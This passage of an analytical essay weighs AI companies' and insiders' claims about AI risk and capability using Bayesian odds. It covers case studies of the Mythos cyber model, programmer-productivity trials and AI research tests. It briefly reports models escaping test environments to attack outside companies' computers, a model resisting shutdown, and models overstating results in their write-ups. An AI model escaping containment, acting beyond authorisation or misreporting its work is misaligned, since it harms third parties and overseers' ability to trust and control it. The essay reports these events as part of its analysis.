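There are several possible reasons to discount warnings from people who build AI. Ball suggests that Silicon Valley promoted the myth of its own genius so successfully that it came to believe it. People who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to take a job building it, so fifty worried employees at one company are much weaker evidence than fifty people who reached the same opinion separately. Seymour points out that the belief is convenient, because someone who thinks that AI is deadly, and that less scrupulous people will build it anyway, has a reason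 to keep building it. Marcus objects that knowing how to train a model doesn't make anyone an expert on war, or on how the world works in general.

These are all reasons to give insiders' opinions less weight, but not to dismiss them, because a sincere person may have seen evidence of danger. Axios made this point about staff who work with unreleased models, though it also admitted that outsiders cannot check such vague warnings. Coxon reported that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. A marketing campaign would produce more alarm in public than in private. Coxon is only one witness, but Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, supported his account by writing that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Marks said he was speaking for himself, not for the company.

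A critic who accepts the insiders' good faith therefore has to find the mistake in their reasoning by examining what AI systems do and how they might behave. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their supplement that the argument should have started there, and that whether talking about a danger is profitable has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

### Are the claims of capability unreliable?

Bender and Hanna were right that nobody should accept a company's description of its product when the company withholds what outsiders need to test it. But the argument's third step holds only if the evidence of great capability consists mostly of such descriptions, and by late 2026 much of it did not.

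On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI was briefing reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. A reader who distrusts everything OpenAI publishes can still accept the result, since a computer has checked the proof. METR's time horizons also come from outside the companies that build the models. And when AI models that OpenAI was testing attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, the victim was outside OpenAI. Nolan reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. The attack on Hugging Face happened even if Marx is right that such stories impress investors.

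This part of the argument can go out of date quickly, as El Louadi's evidence shows. He wrote in November 2025 that there was no recorded case of autonomous agency or sustained self-improvement by AI. Less than a year later, models had broken out of their test environments and into real companies without being asked to. This is far from the runaway self-improvement that Good imagined, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has shown no autonomy.

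He also argued that progress was becoming more expensive. By his figures, the annual gain on MMLU, a well-known test, fell from 16.1 percentage points to 3.6 between 2021 and 2025, while spending on research rose steeply. But no model can score above 100% on MMLU, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit.

Sixty years without an intelligence explosion is also weak evidence against one. For most of that time computers could not hold a conversation, and nobody on either side of the dispute would have expected them to redesign themselves.

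### What the warnings rest on without the companies' claims

If someone rejects everything AI companies say about their products, how far their estimate of AI risk should fall depends on what it was based on. Suppose two readers, Dana and Omar, both give a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040. Dana thought the chance was 2% until she read Hubinger's post. If she decides that his opinion is worthless, she should go back to 2%, but no lower, because a worthless opinion isn't evidence against a catastrophe. Omar based his 6% on Bostrom's reasoning and on tests by independent groups, so Hubinger's motives give him no reason to change it.

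Discounting the hype also lowers estimates only for risks that require great capability. Bender and Hanna list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care among AI's dangers. None of these depends on AI soon surpassing humanity, and Bender and Hanna ask governments to take these harms more seriously. Seymour and Marx also think AI already does serious damage. If these critics are right about the hype, estimates of the risk of a machine takeover should fall, while estimates of the harms they care about should stay the same or rise. Most of the critics who supply the premises would not expect the conclusion that AI risk in general is smaller than people claim.

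Even with company claims set aside, it would matter if the case for extinction risk turned out to be weak. The review by Bareis and colleagues is the most systematic attempt to find out whether it is. On 27 September 2024 they searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for articles that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They found 233 articles and kept 81 after removing duplicates and screening first the abstracts and then the full texts. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81.

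Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers measured AI by comparing it with people in games and tests. A considerable proportion described dangerous AI in terms of consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Numerical forecasts were very common and varied widely. One paper suggested that a particular type of AI could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%, while another argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues thought that such figures make guesses look objective. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money and political conditions that advanced AI would need. Bareis and colleagues concluded that the predicted disasters are closer to Brock's "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers must treat as a priority.

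This is a serious criticism of the literature, and it supports the fourth step to some extent, because these papers are where one would hope to find a case that did not depend on company claims. But the review has limits. It acknowledges that its two databases do not cover all publications or, apparently, all scientific views, and that critics of the idea seem to publish elsewhere. Many defenders of the idea also publish elsewhere, since much technical research on AI appears at conferences or as preprints. The search would have missed an experiment in which a model resisted being switched off unless the article used one of the chosen phrases. The findings are also the judgements of three readers, who mostly report them as "many" or "almost no" papers without counts. The search was done almost two years before the incidents of 2026.

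Even a perfect review of this kind could show only that scholars had argued badly. Readers who had relied on those 81 papers should become less confident, but the review would not show that the danger is unlikely.

### Objections that do not depend on hype

Some of the critics' best points would hold even if every company described its products accurately. Seymour argues, for instance, that a language model is a fixed mathematical function that runs when somebody uses it, and that it has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may find it useful to say that a model "wants" to avoid being switched off, but in his view this only describes a regularity in its output. He accuses people who warn of a takeover of first using goals as a convenient description, then treating them as real causes that could give rise to further goals such as self-preservation.

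Philosophers disagree about this. Daniel Dennett held that a system has goals and beliefs if people can reliably predict what it will do by ascribing them to it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies his view to AI and concludes that if researchers cannot explain a system well without treating it as an agent, that is at least good evidence that it is one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* is closer to Seymour's view, finding no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

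Experiments may help show whether language models have goals. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) starts from the worry that models learn to imitate human writing, so text that sounds purposeful is weak evidence of a goal. The paper therefore looks for an internal state that represents a model's current sub-goal while it writes computer code, and that works the same way when the task is reworded. If researchers could alter such a state and the model then pursued something else, it would be hard to argue that the goal was only a manner of speaking.

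Much of this dispute, however, doesn't need to be settled to estimate risk. A chess program can beat almost everyone without any desire to win. Seymour allows that describing models as having goals predicts their behaviour well in the circumstances people have tested. Hugging Face, or anybody else whose computers a model might break into, needs to know whether those predictions also hold in untested circumstances.

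Grba similarly objects that software built to pursue a fixed objective has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. This misses the usual argument, in which control over people and resources is only a means to some other goal. Andreessen sees a contradiction in imagining machines clever enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a coding error or a badly worded rule leads them astray. But a clever tax lawyer is better than a stupid one at following a badly worded law to a result its drafters never wanted.

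Marcus disputes a later step in the argument. He expects superintelligent machines to exist eventually and is willing to suppose that they want to take over. But he does not see how they would kill everyone, and says he has never seen a good explanation. This is a good reason to distinguish extinction from lesser harms. If he is right, estimates of the probability of extinction should fall, but a war with machines could still kill a tenth of humanity, which most people would call a catastrophe.

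Others think people will have plenty of chances to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". They also describe the argument that a superintelligence would want to preserve people because it would need them to supply its electricity and chips, much as people need plants to supply oxygen. They doubt this dependence would last, since a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets or persuade people to help it. They are more sympathetic to the idea of stopping before such a system exists. But companies may not stop. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as understanding the danger but being "locked in a race".

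Ball's objection has the least to do with any estimate. He describes Hinton telling a BBC interviewer that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", to which the interviewer could only reply with a stunned "Wow". Ball blames a culture that treats technologists as the only experts on what their technology will do to society, and he quotes Bender's complaint about how the news was constructing expertise. His claim that the industry imposed the story of human extinction is hard to reconcile with his own mention of Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI. But his point about expertise is fair. People like Hubinger are the right ones to ask how a model behaves when someone tries to switch it off. But an engineer at Anthropic may know no more than anybody else about whether governments would notice the danger in time, or whether power companies and armies could respond. A figure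 such as "more than 10%" depends on the answers to all these questions.

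## How much a claim from an interested party should count

Dana went back to her earlier estimate once she decided that Hubinger's opinion was worthless. People who distrust a company usually still think its word is worth something, and they can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to work out how much it should change their estimates.

### Bayes' rule in odds

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, meaning one chance that a claim is true for every nine that it is false. When new evidence arrives, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

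new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a company announces that its new AI system can break into well-defended computer networks. Before the announcement, four people each thought there was a 10% chance that the system could do this, and they differ only in how they think the company behaves (all the figures are invented).

| | Would announce it if true | Would announce it if false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
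|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Tomas | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Lena | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| Kofi | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 5% |

Priya trusts the company, so her odds rise from 1:9 to 9:9, a probability of 50%. Tomas thinks it might well make the announcement to please investors even if the system lacked the ability, so his odds rise only to 1.5:9, or 1:6. If there were 100 such systems, on his assumptions ten would have the ability, and the makers of nine of those would announce it. Ninety would lack it, and the makers of 54 would announce it anyway. Nine of the 63 announcements would be true, which is one in seven, or about 14%.

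Lena thinks the announcement is worthless as evidence, so she stays at 10%. Only Kofi goes lower, because he suspects that a company with a real break-in tool would keep quiet for fear of regulators, while one with little to sell would boast. He could be right, but he needs a reason like this to lower his estimate, because the company's bias alone doesn't show that it is more likely to make the claim when the claim is false.

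In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, the philosopher Kevin Klement (2002) calls a source like Kofi's "anti-reliable" rather than just unreliable. A magic eight-ball, the toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is unreliable, but it is right half the time, so its "yes" is no reason to believe "no". Klement thought anti-reliable sources were rare, and one of his few examples was teenagers determined to believe the opposite of what their parents believe.

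Tomas can derive his percentages from a judgement about the company's honesty, using a method described in *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009). Suppose he sees a 30% chance that the company reports the truth and a 70% chance that it says whatever suits it, in which case it would make this announcement six times out of seven, whether or not the system has the ability. If the system has the ability, the chance of an announcement is 30% + (70% × 6/7) = 90%. If the system lacks it, a truthful company would not make the announcement, so the chance is 70% × 6/7 = 60%.

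This limits how much the company's claims alone can persuade Tomas. As long as he sees a 60% chance that it would tell the same story if the story were false, his likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7, whether the company describes one successful break-in or fifty.

### When distrust should lower an estimate

Priya later learns from an exposé that the company often makes such announcements about systems that turn out to be ordinary. If she accepts Tomas's figures, she should lower her estimate from 50% to 14%, because she had given the announcement too much weight. Tomas may read the same exposé, but he has already allowed for exaggeration, so lowering his estimate again would count the company's bias twice.

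People rarely remember what went into an estimate. Someone may think of 10% as their starting point when years of news stories based on company announcements have already raised it from 3%. In that case, they should correct downward, as Priya did. One way to check for this is to ask what they would believe if they had seen only accidents, outside tests and arguments independent of the companies.

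An argument that relies on what other people believe can be corrected in the same way. Someone might argue that AI engineers fear their own systems, and that the best explanation is something frightening they have seen. Klement considers arguments of this form legitimate but vulnerable to a better explanation of the belief, such as pressure to conform. Such an explanation would defeat the argument, but the engineers could still be right.

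### The genetic fallacy and independent tests

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false merely by where it came from. Klement imagines a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that she can't win election otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives a real example. When Western countries considered public smoking bans, the tobacco industry was quick to mention that Nazi Germany had passed the first one. But who passed the first ban has no bearing on whether smoke harms bystanders' lungs.

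A listener can still consider a speaker's motive when choosing the likelihood ratio, as Tomas did. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, the computer scientist Andrew Ng lists several incentives for spreading fear of AI, including attention and the chance to play saviour. He concedes, however, that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about the substance matter most.

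A company's motives matter less when there are good independent tests of its claim. Suppose outside experts use the company's system to attack a copy of a bank's network. A system with the claimed ability would get in nine times out of ten, and a system without it once in 200 attempts. If it gets in, the ratio is 0.9/0.005 = 180, and Lena goes from 10% to 95%, Tomas from 14% to 97% and Priya from 50% to 99%. If it fails, Lena drops to about 1% and Priya to 9%. Lena and Priya started 40 points apart because of their opinions of the company, but either result brings them within eight points of each other.

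Outsiders can run such tests only if they have access to the system. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in April that AI companies were becoming less transparent as their models grew more powerful, and that the US federal government required no transparency. When outsiders can't check a claim, they have to judge it by the credibility of whoever made it.

### Hearing the same claim many times

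The company's chief executive repeats the announcement in an interview, and three newspapers and a podcast report it. Tomas should stay at 14%, because all five reports come from one company that had already decided what to say. If he multiplied his odds by 1.5 again for each report, he would go up to 56%.

How much a repeated claim adds depends on how its source goes wrong. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model an unreliable instrument as one that gives random answers. A second "yes" from an instrument that may be unreliable adds a little support, because a random one might have given a "no" the second time. With Tomas's figures, it would raise his estimate from 14% to 15%. Bovens and Hartmann also found that, under some conditions, two reports from one instrument support a hypothesis more than one report from each of two instruments.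 In their numerical example, the probability reaches 80% with one instrument and 77% with two.

A company's press office answers with a steady bias, not at random. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, argues that most unreliable sources in science do the same, for example because researchers falsify results to please a sponsor. Such a source will say "yes" again whatever the truth, so its second "yes" adds no evidence. Claveau's example is the OPERA experiment, which seemed to show subatomic particles called neutrinos travelling faster than light. Repeating it with the same equipment would have reproduced any fault in that equipment.

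A second team measured the neutrinos with a different detector but used the same beam, so its result was only partly independent. Rival AI companies are also only partly independent, because they have separate engineers but many of the same reasons to exaggerate. If a rival as trustworthy as the first company confirmed the claim entirely independently, Tomas would raise his estimate to 20%. Since the two companies share some of their bias, his estimate should be between 14% and 20%.

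Additional positive reports can make a source less credible. Bovens and Hartmann describe an instrument that probably isn't reliable and that, if unreliable, usually gives positive results. As it reports one unlikely result after another, people come to suspect that it would give a positive result whatever the truth, and in some cases their confidence in the hypothesis falls. A company that announces a historic breakthrough every month may have the same effect on its audience.

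### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker neither gains nor loses directly by making it, whether it is true or false. In the standard analysis, *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel studied a well-informed speaker and a listener who acts on what the speaker says. They found that a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's can still pass on some information, but only in vague terms.

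Suppose the power of an AI system can be anything from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and its maker wants people to think it is 10 points more powerful than it is. If people believed exact figures, the company would add 10 to the true one, so people learn not to believe them. But the company can credibly say either "below 30" or "above 30", which lead people to estimate the midpoints, 15 and 65. If the system is at exactly 30, the company would like people to think 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it has no preference. With a weaker system it prefers to say "below 30", and with a stronger one "above 30", so both statements are honest.

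The more the company wants to exaggerate, the less it can say credibly. If it wanted people to overestimate by 25 points or more, its claims would give them no information. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) calls this "babbling" and notes that talk can be completely uninformative when the speaker wants the same response whatever the facts. A company comes close to that if it wants investors' money however good its system is, and Lena's ratio of 1 is then about right.

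Wolitzky also mentions an argument that a speaker who wants to be rated highly can credibly "confess" to being at the very bottom of the scale. By the same reasoning, a company that profits from looking powerful is more believable when it admits its system failed a test than when it reports a success.

### Costly signals, and withholding a product

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer if it breaks its word. Its examples include public commitments to test AI models and large investments in testing facilities. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), on how developers show good intentions, suggests asking how easily someone could send a signal without doing what it stands for.

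The likelihood ratio depends less on how much a party gives up to back its claim than on whether it would lose more if the claim were false. An expensive advertising campaign costs the same whether or not the product works. Letting a competitor's engineers test the product for a month does little harm to an honest company but would reveal that a dishonest one's claims are false.

Refusing to sell a product on safety grounds looks costly because the company gives up sales. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected partners, so that they could repair their software first. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in his blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction sounded necessary. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising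 and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) accepted that the fear might be justified in this case, but called fear "pretty effective marketing".

Anthropic did not give up all revenue from the model, since it offered it to partners at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). It also published a 244-page description of the model, the first time it had done so for a model most readers couldn't buy, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It later released Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards, at twice the price of its previous flagship, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Withholding the model therefore only postponed some of the sales, and the months of publicity may have helped Anthropic charge more.

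That doesn't prove the refusal was a stunt. Its weight as evidence depends on how much more likely the company is to withhold a dangerous model than an ordinary one. If it would withhold 60% of dangerous models and 20% of ordinary ones, the ratio is 3, and a 10% estimate that the model is dangerous rises to 25%. If the value of publicity would lead it to withhold 40% of ordinary models, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the estimate rises only to 14%, the same as Tomas's estimate after a mere announcement.

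In this case the partners' access is better evidence than the refusal. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about. The makers can check whether a reported flaw is real, so a bluff would have been hard to keep up.

### People who play risk down

The same rule applies to executives and investors who dismiss the danger. If an investor in AI would call it harmless whether or not it was, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it isn't evidence either way. Someone who had lowered their risk estimate from 10% to 5% because of that statement should return to 10%, so discounting the claim raises the estimate.

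Ng considers warnings of human extinction closer to science fiction than science, and he objects to rules that would burden open-source developers. He says openly that he strongly favours open source. Readers can consider that preference when weighing his opinion, but it does not refute his arguments about what a particular law would do.

A company's silence can also be evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to situations in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose a company cannot falsify its safety tests, but publishes 90% of the good results and only 20% of the bad ones. Silence is then eight times as likely after a bad result as after a good one. If people know that the company ran a test and it publishes nothing, someone who saw a 10% chance of a bad result should raise that to 47%. The inference is weaker if the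 company often withholds good results too, for example to protect its methods from competitors.

### Claims that a system is safe

Makers also say that their systems are safe, often because tests found nothing wrong. How much this claim should count depends on how thoroughly they tested and who reports the result. Hahn and colleagues asked 97 school students in South Wales to rate short arguments, including one that a drug was safe because experiments had found no side effects. Some versions mentioned one experiment and others fifty, and the source was either the journal *Science* or a circular email from an address at "wowee". The students found fifty experiments more convincing than one and *Science* more convincing than the email. The extra experiments also counted for more when the source was *Science*, as the Bayesian account predicts.

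Suppose the company that announced the break-in ability now says it has added safeguards that will stop criminals from using it. Before hearing this, Priya and Tomas each thought there was a 10% chance that such safeguards would fail. They trust the company as much as before, so Priya uses a ratio of 9 in favour of the safeguards and Tomas uses 1.5. Priya's estimate of failure drops to 1.2% and Tomas's to 6.9%. If Tomas had accepted the company's assurance as readily as Priya, he would have underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of almost six.

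Criminals can use the system to break into networks only if it is capable of this and its safeguards fail. Treating the two as independent, Priya puts the chance of both at 50% × 1.2% = 0.6%, and Tomas puts it at 14% × 6.9%, or about 1%. Tomas believes less of what the company says about its system's power, but he also believes less of what it says about safety, so his estimate is higher than hers.

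## How accurate claims about AI capability have been

Tomas had to guess how often a company would announce an ability its system lacked. People can make better estimates for real companies because outsiders have now checked many of their claims. Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release was among the most disputed of those claims in 2026.

### The Mythos announcement and its critics

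Anthropic wrote in its announcement *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos had found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw.

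In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus bet that Mythos was probably not as bad as Anthropic made it sound. He still praised Anthropic's restraint, and thought the model could wreak havoc even if it was unreliable at everything except code and mathematics. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he objected that Anthropic had tested Mythos with "sandboxing" turned off, that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

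A browser's sandbox is a barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. Anthropic tested Mythos on an imitation of Firefox that lacked important defences. The model turned flaws into complete attacks in 72% of attempts, but it nearly always used the same two bugs, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the success rate fell to 4.4%. Marcus was right that the test was much easier than attacking a real browser.

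The evidence about open-weight models was weaker. Newport's essay *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* cited an experiment by the security researcher Stanislav Fort, in which eight cheap existing models all identified a flaw that Anthropic had publicised. Newport suggested that Mythos might be little more than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, tuned to do well on a few benchmarks. But a reader pointed out that Fort's team had shown the models the exact piece of code containing the flaw, often with a hint about what to look for. The team described the result as an upper bound on what the models could do if they had to search all the code without help.

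In remarks published by the AI Now Institute, its chief AI scientist Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, criticized Anthropic for giving no comparison with existing security tools and no false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be flaws. Withholding the model also made Anthropic's claims harder for independent experts to check. Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, compared the announcement to a highlight reel. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews.

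### What outside checks found

Six weeks later, in its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave the figure Khlaaf had asked for. Mythos had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. If the rest are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are real and serious.

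Software maintainers judged many flaws to be less severe than Claude did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public list of findings almost five months after the launch. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Of the five flaws Mythos had reported in curl, a common tool for transferring data, only one was a genuine vulnerability.

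Garrity also doubted that nine in ten of Mythos's findings were real, because Anthropic had withdrawn 245 and the maintainers had fixed only 202. But more than 2,000 others still awaited a fix. Withdrawing a false report usually takes less time than writing a patch, so the closed cases probably understate the share of findings that are real.

The UK government's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos and tested whether it could carry out cyberattacks. The institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps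 on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, which simulated industrial systems. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that, a month later, a newer version of Mythos took over the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

These simulated networks had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and said it did not know how the model would do against good defences. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, likened the test to scoring a goal against the world's worst goalkeeper.

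Benchmark results count against Marcus's third objection, that Mythos was only incrementally better. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how Mythos did on two benchmarks, built by university researchers, that test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome. Mythos gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 21 cases, which no other model did in any case under the same conditions. On ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws, Mythos succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, but ExploitBench's creators verified the results.

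ExploitBench also included one kind of sandbox, and Mythos escaped it in more than half the cases. That partly answers the complaint that defences were disabled, though controlling a browser tab doesn't give control of the whole computer.

The AI Security Institute's trend estimates also suggest a jump in cyber capabilities. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that these capabilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, then found that both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the faster trend.

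It is less certain whether Mythos is also unusually good at finding flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds them better than other models. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. This comparison favours Anthropic, but the two models searched different versions of the code.

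### The release two months later

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a model like Mythos. On 9 June, just over a week after filing for its share sale, it released a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the safeguards are filters that block requests in high-risk areas such as hacking and biology, and usually pass them to a weaker model. Vetted partners got a separate version, Mythos 5.

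In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus traced a pattern he called "Scare, hype, release" back to 2019, when OpenAI described its text generator GPT-2 as too dangerous to release and later released it. Several people who signed that announcement went on to found Anthropic.

The timing gives Marcus reason to be suspicious, but Anthropic did not release the unfiltered model it had withheld. A model that is dangerous to sell unfiltered can be safe to sell with a filter that stops it from writing attacks. Marcus also remarked that the world had not ended, but that is weak evidence about a model the public never received. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported a marked rise in attacks using other AI tools that autumn.

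Discounting everything in the April announcement would have been a bigger mistake than believing most of it. The flaws were mostly real, although many were less serious than Mythos had rated them, and the increase in attacking ability was large. The critics were right that Anthropic had not yet published enough evidence for anyone to know this.

### Whether AI makes programmers faster

People who use AI can misjudge it even if they have nothing to sell. In a METR trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut that time by 20%. AI actually increased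 it by 19%.

Experts in economics forecast that AI would save the programmers 39% of their time, and experts in machine learning forecast 38%. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from the result to other settings or later models. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects were large, with strict standards, so AI had less to offer them than it would a newcomer.

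Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 57 programmers for a follow-up study, including ten from the first trial. With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time and the newcomers 4% less, but both results were compatible with no saving. The effect had also become harder to measure because many programmers were unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they kept some tasks out of the study because they might be randomly assigned to do them without it. One avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and a person twenty. METR concluded that programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, and that its figures were likely to understate the gain.

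Surveys are easier to run than trials, but they rely on people's own impressions, which misled the programmers in the 2025 trial. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

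Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies that a researcher's total output has at least doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Becker and colleagues had warned that AI can produce longer code that does nothing extra. But Anthropic also wrote in the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos that early claims of large gains from using the model internally had not held up.

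### Whether AI can do research

Several AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested how close they are by asking models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The human method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did best among these models, achieving 15% of the human method's improvement despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully match the human method, even though they already knew of it.

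The models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which is why the article is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". A manager who read only the write-ups would have thought the models were better researchers than they were, even with no exaggeration from marketers.

This test covered a single invention, but others found similar weaknesses. Prime Intellect, a company that ran autonomous research agents without internet access, saw large differences between models but no fundamentally new methods. The CRUX project at Princeton gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes the rejections to a lack of creativity and judgement.

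For smaller, well-defined research tasks, OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks from its researchers without help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that delivers models to users. These are OpenAI's own figures, though the 25% doesn't look like promotion.

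OpenAI's measures of activity are harder to interpret. In August, its agents did about 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that nobody has shown this produced 3.1 times as much science, and that the researchers had also gained much more computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

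### Where the sceptics were overtaken

Anyone who applied the same discount to mathematics would have been badly wrong. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult problems for testing models. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the level saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

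AI has also solved problems that had defeated mathematicians. The breakthrough OpenAI was announcing on the day Coxon resigned concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to prove that a smooth outside force can drive fluid speeds in the equations to infinity. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with a colleague at Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct regardless of who deserves credit for the idea.

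*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems. An Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened it. Bender and Hanna's complaint about GPT-4 and its training data was fair when they made it, but this model could not have copied the proof because nobody had written it before.

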